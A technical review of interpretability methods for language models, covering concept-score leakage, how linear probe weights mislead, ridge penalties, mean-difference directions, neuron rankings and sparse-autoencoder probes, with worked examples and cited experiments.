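Concept scores often measure more than the concept they are named after, a problem known as leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on images that included no fours or fives. The correct answer to both was always no, so the concepts could not help to tell odd digits from even ones. But a second network that received only the two concept probabilities distinguished odd from even digits with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities varied with how much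 an image resembled a four or a five, which was related to which digit it showed.

Leakage can be much worse when the model learns the concepts and the final task together. In another of their experiments, the label depended on whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of the numbers. A classifier given the correct values of those two concepts can reach an AUROC of at most 0.875, because the label depends on the third number when only one of the two is positive. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its scores for the two concepts also encoded information about the third number. A person who assumed that each score measured only the concept it was named for would be misled about why the model gave its answer.

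The obvious remedy for leakage is to round every concept score to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that rounding brought accuracy back to about 50% on data whose concepts were uninformative. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) seems too optimistic in saying that a model with yes-or-no concepts learned separately from the task has no leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random boundaries, could capture a good deal about the images.

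CB-LLM, a language model with a concept bottleneck, shows how hard it is to make concept names match what the concept scores measure. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT suggest 208 to 476 concepts for each dataset. They scored each training text on every concept by the similarity between the text's sentence embedding and the concept's, trained the language model and a concept layer to reproduce the scores, and put a sparse linear classifier on top. On film reviews, the classifier was 94.1% accurate, close to the 94.6% of an ordinary fine-tuned model. Human raters judged how well each concept's name fitted the texts that activated it most. Ratings averaged 4.12 out of 5 across four datasets, compared with 2.75 for an earlier method, although the two methods tied at 3.47 on film reviews.

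However, the accuracy depends partly on a step that uses the correct class labels. ChatGPT suggested concepts separately for each class. Before training, Sun and colleagues set a concept's score to zero whenever the text belonged to a different class. If "overpriced" is a concept for negative reviews, a positive review that complains about the price gets a zero for it. The concept layer therefore learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review". Sun and colleagues regard this step as correcting bad scores, and it raised accuracy on film reviews from 90.1% to 94.1%. Leaking the label into the concepts could also explain the gain, and they don't distinguish between the two explanations.

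In one of their demonstrations, removing "overpriced" from the classifier for restaurant and business reviews changed 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews did say something was overpriced. The other 21% may be that model's mistakes, or reviews in which the "overpriced" score reflected something else.

Some researchers think the worry about leakage has gone too far. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) points out that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage has to sacrifice accuracy. He argues that some leakage is benign, because a model with leakage can still respond properly when someone corrects its concepts, provided it was trained with such corrections. He also considers it ill-posed to claim that leakage makes models uninterpretable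 without defining interpretability, which is much the same as Lipton's complaint.

This is a good defence of leaky models as tools that people can correct, but a weaker defence of their explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. But if a prediction depended only on the named concepts, they would fully explain it, however often the model was wrong, and the claim about probes requires only a full explanation.

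### Whether visible weights help people

Even if a classifier passes every test, with few weights, meaningful inputs and no leakage, whether people make better use of it is still an empirical question. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw a model with two features (bathrooms and floor area), and others saw one with eight. Within each group, some saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from how the experimenters presented the model.

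In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But they were no more inclined to follow those predictions than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following the model more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were.

The experimenters also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices.

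Visible weights didn't make people worse at correcting the model in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, suggests why. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but the difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the unusual combination.

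The participants were lay people doing one kind of task, so these results are not a general case against transparent models. The experimenters had used the visible weights to work out which apartments would fool the model, and someone debugging a probe is more like them than like the participants. But the eight-feature model with visible weights was the hardest to simulate in the first two experiments, even though its features were familiar things like floor area and distance from the subway. A probe with 48 unnamed neurons is much harder to read. Making a model smaller also may not help with every task. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to tell which of two models was more accurate.

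### SPIN's own evidence

SPIN and the usual linear head on the last layer are both linear classifiers with visible weights, and both take activations from the frozen model unchanged. Jiao and colleagues say the usual head, unlike SPIN, lacks interpretability because it treats the language model as a black box. But if these shared properties make SPIN a white box, they make the usual head one too. For GPT2-XL, the usual head also has fewer inputs, 1,600 compared with roughly 9,000 in SPIN's most accurate version. SPIN adds a way to choose a small set of neurons and see which layers they come from.

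The paper's main evidence on this point is a set of plots for GPT2-XL showing how the activations of the most heavily weighted neurons differ between positive and negative film reviews, and how the classifier separates the two classes better as it uses more layers. The plots help show where the accuracy comes from, but a neuron can separate the two classes without having a meaning that anyone could name.

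The appendix shows word-by-word colouring for only one example sentence. In GPT2-XL, the colours should follow the sentiment of the sentence so far. With both SPIN and the ordinary head, they change several times over the phrase "couldn't find myself agreeing more with". Jiao and colleagues judge SPIN's colours clearer at words such as "despite" and "nonetheless", and they conclude that the method shows how each word contributes to the classification of the whole text.

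One sentence whose colouring looks right is weak support for that conclusion. The SPIN paper could have tested whether deleting "despite" from this sentence and many like it changed the score for the whole text as the colours implied. It also didn't test whether people could predict SPIN's answers from its weights, or whether the selected neurons respond to the same things in other kinds of text.

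## Reading a probe's weights

SPIN's selection step treats neurons with large weights as important. Neuroscientists have often read classifiers of brain recordings in the same way, but Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that this can be badly misleading. A classifier can put a large weight on a channel, such as one electrode, that contains no information about what the classifier predicts, because that channel helps to cancel the noise in another.

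### Weights that cancel noise

Their simplest example has only two channels, and it carries over to hidden states. Suppose that coordinate 1 is the sum of a review's sentiment, s, and something unrelated, d, such as the review's length, while coordinate 2 reflects only the length:

h₁ = s + d

h₂ = d

Subtracting coordinate 2 from coordinate 1 gives exactly s, so the best linear probe has the weights 1 and −1. The weights are equal in magnitude, although coordinate 2 alone is useless for telling good reviews from bad ones.

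A channel that is uninformative by itself can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, two classes have averages of 1.5 and −1.5 in channel 1 and the same average in channel 2, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Its score has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone, so the larger weight on channel 2 isn't a flaw in the fitting.

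So coordinate 2 is important only in the sense that the probe's scores would get worse without it. It holds no information about sentiment, so anyone who reads the weights as showing where the activations contain sentiment will be wrong about it.

The remedy that Haufe and colleagues propose is to convert the weights into an activation pattern, which gives the amount by which each coordinate tends to change when the score rises by one:

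a_j = cov(h_j, score) / var(score)

In matrix form, this is a = Σw / var(score), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Suppose that s and d are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 4. The probe's score is s, which has a covariance of 1 with coordinate 1 and 0 with coordinate 2, so the pattern is (1, 0). If the coordinates were uncorrelated, each entry in the pattern would be proportional to the weight times the coordinate's variance, and there would be no noise to cancel. This rarely happens in brain data, and there is no reason to expect it in hidden states.

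To see how much the conversion helps, Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, in which a strong distractor overlapped with a weak signal. The weights of an unpenalised logistic classifier had a correlation of 0.44 with the signal's true pattern. An L1 penalty raised this to 0.65 and an L2 penalty to 0.76. The patterns computed from the same three classifiers had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. The classifiers also put large weights on a group of channels that contained only the distractor, and did so consistently across the datasets, so a significance test would not have caught the mistake.

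A pattern also has limits, because it includes every coordinate that rises and falls with the score, whatever the reason. If horror films get worse reviews, a coordinate that tracks horror will appear in the pattern for sentiment. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes the same problem in neural networks, where the directions of two concepts become entangled if the concepts tend to occur together in the training data.

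### Quiet directions

Noise cancelling would occur even with unlimited data. Emneby and colleagues describe another way weights can mislead, which comes mostly from having too few examples. They analyse probes that predict a number, such as a birth year, by least squares.

Their derivation describes each hidden state by its coordinates along principal directions, which are perpendicular directions chosen so that these coordinates are uncorrelated. The probe's squared error then splits into a separate problem for each direction. Let z be the coordinate along one direction and f the target, both shifted to have a mean of zero. With an L2 penalty of strength λ, a combination known as ridge regression, the best weight w minimises

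Σ_i (w z_i − f_i)² + λw²

over the n training examples. Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by n gives

w = cov(z, f) / (var(z) + λ/n)

In a sample of n examples, a direction z unrelated to the target f typically has a covariance with it of about sd(z)·sd(f)/√n by chance, where sd is the standard deviation. Without a penalty, the probe divides this covariance by var(z), which gives a weight of about sd(f)/(sd(z)·√n). This weight is larger for directions along which the hidden states vary less.

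The following invented example has 8,000 training examples, a target with a variance of 1 and a penalty of either zero or 10,000.

| | Quiet, unrelated direction | Loud direction with a real signal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.01 | 10 |
| Covariance with the target | 0.00011, by chance | 5 |
| Weight without a penalty | 1.12 | 0.05 |
| Weight with the penalty | 0.00009 | 0.049 |
| Unpenalised weight × standard deviation | 0.011 | 0.5 |

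Without the penalty, the unrelated direction has 22 times the weight of the real signal. The penalty adds λ/n = 1.25 to both variances, which barely changes a variance of 100 but raises one of 0.0001 to about 1.25.

The last row shows why the unpenalised probe can still predict well. A direction's effect on the score depends on both its weight and how much the hidden states vary along it, and by that measure the real signal matters 45 times more. Weight times standard deviation is therefore a better guide to what drives the probe's scores than weight alone.

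The penalty has a large effect on interventions, which move the hidden state along the probe's direction. Without a penalty, that direction is almost exactly the quiet direction, so swapping two people's values along it would change the real-signal coordinate by only about 0.2% of the difference between them. With the penalty, swapping along the probe's direction would change that coordinate by almost the whole difference.

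### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

The birth-year experiment from the opening section follows this arithmetic closely. Emneby and colleagues took the hidden state after layer 8 at the last token of each name, for 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. They read the model's predicted decade from the digit it would write after "was born in 19".

| Direction | Probe's squared error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the intervention-trained direction |
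|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Best ridge probe, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Trained on interventions | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The intervention loss is the squared error in the predicted decade after an interchange. The loss is also 13.7 with no intervention. The direction in the last row comes from the Distributed Alignment Search method.

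Two further checks support the explanation. Of the 4,096 principal directions, 3,976 had covariances with birth year within three standard errors of zero, about what chance would produce. Emneby and colleagues also found that no combination of the 100 directions with the largest unpenalised weights would shift the predicted decade.

The probes in the table were fitted and evaluated on the same people, which makes the unpenalised probe look better than it is. With 4,096 coordinates and 8,000 examples, it could fit about half the variance of a random target. An ordinary held-out test would have shown that this probe was bad. With a fifth of the people held out, its error rate rose from 0.05 in training to 0.38 on the new people, while the ridge probe's rose from 0.27 to 0.28.

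This did not hold in their other experiment, on a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process. The unpenalised probe's held-out error was about a tenth of the ridge probe's, but shifting the hidden states along the unpenalised probe's directions barely changed the output.

The penalty in the table was also selected from about a dozen because it had the lowest intervention loss. Choosing it by prediction error, as is usual, might have given a less faithful direction. But the selection can't explain the whole result, because every candidate was trained only on birth years, and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would be almost perpendicular to the intervention-trained one. The loss of 7.1 is still far from zero, so a good deal remains unexplained. The result also comes from a single large model, and the theory does not cover logistic probes, which are more common.

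### What a penalty can and can't fix

Haufe and colleagues argue that penalties don't make weights readable, while Emneby and colleagues recommend a penalty. The ridge formula shows how both can be right. As λ grows, the variance in the denominator matters less, and the weights become proportional to each direction's covariance with the target, which for a least-squares probe is the activation pattern. A stronger penalty therefore brings the weights closer to the pattern, but at ordinary strengths they still differ from it.

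In the sentiment and length example, the weight on coordinate 2 is −4/(4 + λ/n) times the weight on coordinate 1. The penalty that eliminated the quiet direction, with λ/n = 1.25, still leaves this ratio at −0.76. λ/n would have to exceed 36 to bring the ratio's magnitude below 0.1.

Very strong penalties also have a drawback. In the birth-year experiment, the principal direction with the most variance has a variance of 25,570. Its covariance with birth year would typically be about 1.8 by chance. A perfect predictor with the same variance as the best ridge direction would have a covariance only slightly larger than that. This may be why the ridge direction in Llama-2-7B became less aligned with the intervention-trained one again when the penalty was too strong.

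### Fitted directions and mean differences

When the target is a label with two values, the pattern of a least-squares probe is proportional to the mean difference, which is the average hidden state of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. Nobody needs to train a probe to compute it. The common ways to get a direction differ in what they assume:

| Direction | Works best when | Main weakness |
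|---|---|---|
| Logistic, no penalty | Examples far outnumber coordinates | No finite solution if the classes separate perfectly |
| Logistic or least squares with L2 | The signal is not confined to quiet directions | Still cancels noise, and depends on the penalty |
| Logistic or least squares with L1 | A few coordinates carry the signal | Arbitrary choice among correlated coordinates |
| Mean difference | The classes differ in nothing but the property | Picks up anything correlated with the property |

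*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the weights of an unpenalised logistic probe can grow without limit. If some set of weights separates the training examples perfectly, doubling all of them lowers the loss further. As the weights grow, their direction tends towards the separator with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples closest to the boundary.

An L1 penalty can be arbitrary in how it divides weight between similar coordinates. If two coordinates are exact copies of each other, weights of 0.6 and 0, 0.3 and 0.3, or 0 and 0.6 all give the same scores. The absolute values sum to 0.6 each time, so the L1 penalty is also the same, whereas an L2 penalty is lowest for the equal split. If the copies differ by a little noise, L1 tends to keep whichever fits the sample better, and another sample may reverse the choice. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained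 Language Models* (2020) combined the two penalties for a similar reason, since neurons often work in groups.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued for using the mean difference as the probe's direction. A model may represent truth along one direction and another feature along a direction that isn't perpendicular to it. Logistic regression then tilts away from the other feature to cancel its interference, as in the noise cancelling described earlier, so the probe's direction is no longer the truth direction.

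They tested the idea by adding directions to LLaMA-2's hidden states while the model judged false statements about Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model called the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. When both directions were fitted to statements about cities, the mean-difference direction scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model and the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13, although the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.58 and 0.55.

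Some of the advantage in the smaller model may come from the length of the vector added. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it would raise its own probe's score for the average false statement to that of the average true statement. For the mean difference, this length is the full distance between the two averages, and for any other direction it is shorter. A large effect also doesn't prove that a direction is correctly labeled. The mean difference between probable and improbable text that had no factual content scored 0.70 in the smaller model, even though it was a poor classifier of truth.

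*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* controls for step size by comparing directions at strengths that disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. It tests directions ranging from the plain mean difference to that of a classifier that corrects for the variation within each class, in three models from different companies. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best classifiers had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But adding the best truthfulness classifier's direction to the hidden states shifted the models towards true answers only 21 to 64% as much as adding the mean difference did.

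For sentiment, the best classifier's direction shifted the output about as much as the mean difference. Some directions between these two did 27 to 56% better, but this advantage shrank or vanished when the texts used to fit the directions matched those used to test them. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for changing the output was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for classifying was.

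Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found similar evidence in image networks. In *Navigating Neural Space*, they added known features to images, such as a printed timestamp, and measured how each one changed the activations. Mean differences matched these changes better than classifier weights did in every layer they tested, although the classifiers separated the images better. The comparison slightly favours mean differences, because the measured changes are themselves differences between activations with and without the feature.

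The choice between a logistic direction and a mean difference sometimes hardly matters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, the average similarity was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest examples overlapped more.

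### Ranking neurons

People also rank individual neurons by the size of their weights in a linear probe, as in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018). The usual check is to retrain the same probe on only the top few neurons and treat high accuracy as evidence for the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out that this confuses the quality of the probe with the quality of the ranking, because a good probe can reach high accuracy even when the ranking is bad.

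They separated the two by pairing each of three rankings with two kinds of probe, in 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual version of BERT. The first ranking used a linear probe's weights. The second used a Gaussian probe, which models the neurons' values as bell curves, and added the most useful neuron at each step. The third used no probe and ranked neurons by the difference between their average activations.

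In about half of the combinations, the rankings beat a random order with either probe. In the other half, one of the probes did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own ranking. When the linear probe used only a few neurons, it was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with the ranking from its own weights.

Antverg and Belinkov then tested whether BERT uses the top-ranked neurons. They shifted the neurons' activations from the average for one value of an attribute towards the average for another, such as from masculine to feminine, and counted how often the output was the same word with the attribute changed. For Spanish gender at layer 2, this happened 37% of the time with 50 neurons from the mean-difference ranking, 29% with 50 from the linear weights and 25% with 80 from the Gaussian ranking. The mean-difference ranking usually did best, but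 for English tense at the last layer, the linear weights reached 51% with 60 neurons, against 46% with 30 for mean differences.

This test is also biased towards ranking neurons by mean difference, because it shifts each neuron in proportion to its mean difference and so shifts the neurons at the top of that ranking most. That ranking also caused more errors of other kinds, as one would expect from larger shifts.

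### Choosing and reporting a direction

A simple precaution is to refit the probe on random subsets of the data and compare the directions. Gao and colleagues did this 20 times, dropping a random fifth of the examples each time, and calculated the average cosine similarity between the directions. The median was 0.90 for logistic probes with a tuned L2 penalty and 0.81 for those with a fixed one. Mean differences were more stable on average than either, but as classifiers they were about seven percentage points less accurate than the tuned probes, averaged over layers. Instability is a good reason to distrust a direction, but the misleading weights in simulations by Haufe and colleagues were stable too, so stability is weaker evidence in a direction's favour.

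Comparing the fitted direction with the mean difference is also useful. If they are close, it matters little which one is used. If they are far apart, the probe may be cancelling a correlated feature or fitting noise in low-variance directions, and the variance along its direction helps distinguish these cases. In the birth-year experiment, the useless probe's direction had less than a hundredth of the variance of the best ridge probe's. High variance isn't a goal in itself, though, since the best ridge direction put little weight on the highest-variance principal direction.

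The effect of a penalty's value depends on how the probe is fitted. Emneby and colleagues add their penalty to the total squared error, so their λ of 10,000 is equivalent to 1.25 in software that averages the error over 8,000 examples. Gao and colleagues divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting, so that a few loud coordinates don't dominate the choice of penalty, and convert the weights back afterwards. If the quiet and loud directions in the earlier example were coordinates, the same penalty would then give them weights of 0.50 and 0.022, so the unrelated one would again be 22 times larger, as it was without a penalty. Yet Pahde and colleagues found that scaling brought classifier weights closer to the true concept directions in their image networks, so it is safer to fit the probe both ways and see whether the direction changes.

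## Explaining a decision with neurons and sparse features

Even a well-chosen direction is a list of thousands of weights, so explaining a probe's decision in words requires splitting the score into a few pieces and describing what each piece responds to. Some researchers use the language model's own neurons as the pieces, while others train a sparse autoencoder and use its learned units, called latents.

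### Probes limited to a few neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that use at most k neurons, a method they call k-sparse probing. With k = 1, the probe finds the single neuron that best predicts the label. Raising k shows how many neurons are needed to predict it well. They probed neurons inside the feed-forward blocks rather than coordinates of the hidden state. A feed-forward block applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which makes a single neuron more likely to have a meaning of its own.

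Finding the best k neurons requires searching many possible sets. In the smallest model Gurnee and colleagues study, a layer has 2,048 neurons, which gives about 1.4 billion possible sets of three. They first discard the neurons whose average activations differ least between the classes. For small k, they then use an optimisation method that provably finds the best set of the remaining neurons. For larger k, they train a probe, drop the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeat.

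The provable method partly addresses Antverg and Belinkov's objection that a probe can perform well even when the neuron ranking is bad, because no other set of candidates would give the probe a lower loss. The initial filter also removes neurons that only cancel noise, like coordinate 2 in the sentiment and length example, because their averages are the same in both classes. Removing them can lower accuracy, but it makes the remaining weights easier to interpret.

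"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" probed for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The result is early and the models are small by current standards, so the details may not carry over to larger ones.

In the early layers, neurons that detected compound words such as "social security" also fired for many unrelated phrases. Yet the summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination in the data. A probe on those three neurons would be accurate, but no short description of any one neuron would explain the probe's decision.

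The middle layers had neurons that seemed to respond to one kind of text, such as French or code in the programming language Go. Fixing a French neuron at zero raised the 70-million-parameter model's loss on French text by 8%. In the largest model, doing the same raised the loss by only 0.2%.

The number of neurons a probe needs can be misleading. Suppose one neuron predicts "athlete" poorly but several together predict it well. The model might spread the property over neurons with several meanings, or it might have a separate neuron for each sport. Gurnee and colleagues found sport-specific neurons by checking which ones fired together, since only one of them fired for each athlete. Average activations for every token showed that most of these neurons responded to a sport in general, not just to its athletes, though the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

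A single neuron's high score can mislead too. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles, which were so rare among the randomly sampled negative examples that they barely affected the score.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to find units with clearer meanings than neurons have. It is a small network with an encoder, which turns a hidden state h into latent activations f, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild h from them:

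f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = b_dec + Σ_i f_i d_i

Here σ is a non-linear function that leaves no activation below zero, and d_i is the direction of latent i. Training needs no labels. It uses the hidden states of a large number of tokens and minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activating many latents or activating them strongly. Some versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations for each token. There are usually many more latents than coordinates in the hidden state. A common autoencoder for Google's Gemma-2-9B has 16,384 latents for a hidden state of 3,584 coordinates, but only a small share of the latents are active at any one token.

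In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method to extract many interpretable latents from a one-layer transformer. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that each latent stands for one concept. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) argues this using a linear autoencoder with perpendicular directions. Rotating the directions within the space they span, and adjusting the activations to match, leaves the reconstruction of every input unchanged. Suppose latent 1 tracks sentiment and latent 2 tracks length. After a 45-degree rotation, each latent is an equal mixture of the two. A probe that reads both latents performs as well as before, but a probe limited to one of them performs worse. The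 sparsity penalty is lower for some rotations than for others, but the rotation with the lowest penalty isn't necessarily the one whose latents a person would find easiest to name.

### Splitting a probe's score into latents

A sparse autoencoder can explain a linear probe that someone has already trained on hidden states. Let e = h − ĥ be the part of the hidden state that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Substituting ĥ + e for h gives

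w·h + b = Σ_i f_i (w·d_i) + w·b_dec + w·e + b

Each latent contributes its activation multiplied by w·d_i, the probe's weight along that latent's direction. With mean pooling, the latent's contribution is the average of this product over the tokens.

The review about the superb acting had the hidden state (2.0, 0.5, −1.0), the probe's weights were (0.8, −1.2, 0.3) and the score was 0.9. Suppose that an invented autoencoder has four latents and a decoder bias of zero:

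| Latent | Direction | Activation | w·d | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for a performance | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 1.5 | 1.36 | 2.04 |
| Complaint about pace | (0, 1, 0) | 1.6 | −1.20 | −1.92 |
| Discussion of films | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| End of a sentence | (0, 0, −1) | 0.2 | −0.30 | −0.06 |
| Reconstruction error | | | | 0.40 |
| Probe's bias | | | | 0.20 |
| Score | | | | 0.90 |

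This is more informative than the table of coordinates in the opening section because it shows that praise and complaint nearly cancel. But the reconstruction error contributes 0.40, more than the four latents' total of 0.30. The reconstruction, (1.8, 0.7, −1.0), has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the real hidden state. The small error has a large effect because it lies almost exactly along the probe's direction.

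Real autoencoders often reconstruct less accurately than this. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied the decomposition to a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Their autoencoder's reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original hidden states. They approximate the probe's score as the sum over latents, omitting the error term w·e. But anyone who has the hidden state can calculate this term exactly, so an explanation can always include it.

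They also rank latents by the size of w·d_i alone. This ranking shows how strongly the probe would respond to each latent if all were equally active, so it is less suited to explaining a particular decision. In the invented example, it would place "end of a sentence" above "discussion of films", although "end of a sentence" contributes only a quarter as much. The ranking is also a poor guide to what the model uses, since only about 12% of the top latents were among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

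Passing the probe's direction itself through the encoder and reading off the active latents fails, for reasons Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*. They studied mean-difference directions, which are much shorter than a typical hidden state, so the encoder's bias dominates the result. For a direction related to accepting correction, the most active latent had an activation of 95.0, compared with 89.1 for the same latent when the input was a vector of zeros.

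Making the direction longer doesn't solve the problem. The encoder's bias compensates for components that hidden states have whatever the text is, but subtracting two averages removes those components. The encoder also can't represent a negative amount of a latent. Of the latents active on the examples used to compute the direction, 51% were more active on the negative examples, so they should have had negative coefficients. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the positive and negative examples separately and then subtracting the latent activations. The decomposition in the table also avoids both problems, because it encodes only real hidden states and allows w·d_i to be negative.

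### Training a probe on latents

One can also train a new probe on the latents. The usual method is to encode each training text's hidden state, select the k latents whose average activations differ most between the two classes, and fit an L1-penalised logistic regression to those latents. A language model then describes each latent based on the texts that activate it most. The new probe's score is b + Σ_i u_i f_i, with one weight u_i per latent, so there is no unexplained remainder. However, this explains the new probe's decisions, which may differ from those of a probe trained on the hidden states.

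The selection step is a bit crude. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) points out that latents can have very different scales. Suppose one latent averages 50 on positive texts and 45 on negative ones, with a lot of overlap, while another averages 2 and 0 with no overlap. The recipe ranks the first latent higher, although the second is a much better classifier. Rescaling the activations helps when k is below about 32 and matters less for larger k.

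The most thorough test of such probes is by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, ranging from the sport an athlete plays to whether a headline appeared on the front page. In the main experiments, they used the last token's hidden state at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Their autoencoders had about 16,000, 131,000 or one million latents, and the probes used 16 or 128 of them. They compared these probes with five methods that used the hidden state directly:

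- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the main principal directions
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text according to the most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees
- a small neural network

Trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever does best on the test data inflates the result. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by choosing the method with the highest AUROC on validation data for each dataset, then measuring its AUROC on separate test data. They then checked whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the results.

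With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. The researchers had expected latents to help more under harder conditions, so they tried training sets with as few as two examples and others in which only 5% of the examples were positive. There was still no average gain, even though in some settings SAE probes did best in validation on as many as 40 datasets. In direct comparisons, logistic regression also did better on average than one SAE probe, both when up to half of the training examples were mislabelled and on eight datasets where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts. The main results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B.

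### Why other studies found an advantage

An earlier experiment at Anthropic had been more encouraging. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024), in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, trained classifiers to recognise harmful questions about biological weapons, using each latent's maximum activation over the prompt's tokens as input. These classifiers did about as well as classifiers using the raw activations, or slightly better, on prompts written by a language model, but slightly worse on prompts written by people.

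The latents outperformed raw activations most on prompts translated into other languages or encoded as strings of characters, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90. This suggests that latents can sometimes generalise better. But the result comes from one topic, and the autoencoder's training data included extra biology text. Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat the work like a colleague's preliminary experiments presented at a lab meeting.

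Pooling probably explains part of the difference from Kantamneni and colleagues' main experiment. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) notes that latents fire at few token positions and a last-token probe reads only one. A latent that fires at "superb" may be inactive at the end of the review, in which case a last-token SAE probe can't use it. The last hidden state may still carry the information in another form.

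Kantamneni and colleagues tested pooling on 60 of their datasets:

| Comparison | Share won by SAE probes |
|---|---|
| Last-token SAE probes against last-token probes | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled SAE probes against last-token probes | 19.6% |
| Pooled or last-token SAE probes against attention-pooled or last-token probes | 8.7% |

Pooling made the SAE probes much more competitive, but they lost more than half of that advantage once the ordinary probes could combine tokens too. Bricken and colleagues had also pooled raw activations, but they took the maximum of each coordinate separately. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this works poorly, which makes sense because the coordinates of a hidden state have no particular meaning.

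Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reported a clearer advantage for latents. They summed each latent's activations over all the tokens in a text and set the total to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise. They trained a logistic regression on all the latents instead of a small selection. On toxic comments in five languages, this classifier had an F1 of about 0.85 to 0.90, while a probe on the last token's hidden state had 0.80 to 0.85. A classifier trained only on English still worked in other languages, but its F1 was 15 to 20% lower than when it was trained on the language being tested.

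The comparison again gave only the latents access to every token. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) identify the choice of baseline as an important difference between this comparison and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues. They caution that the baseline can't be assumed to explain the whole disagreement without a test that matches the models, data and selection methods. Replacing activations with ones and zeros isn't enough by itself, because Kantamneni and colleagues tried that and found no significant benefit.

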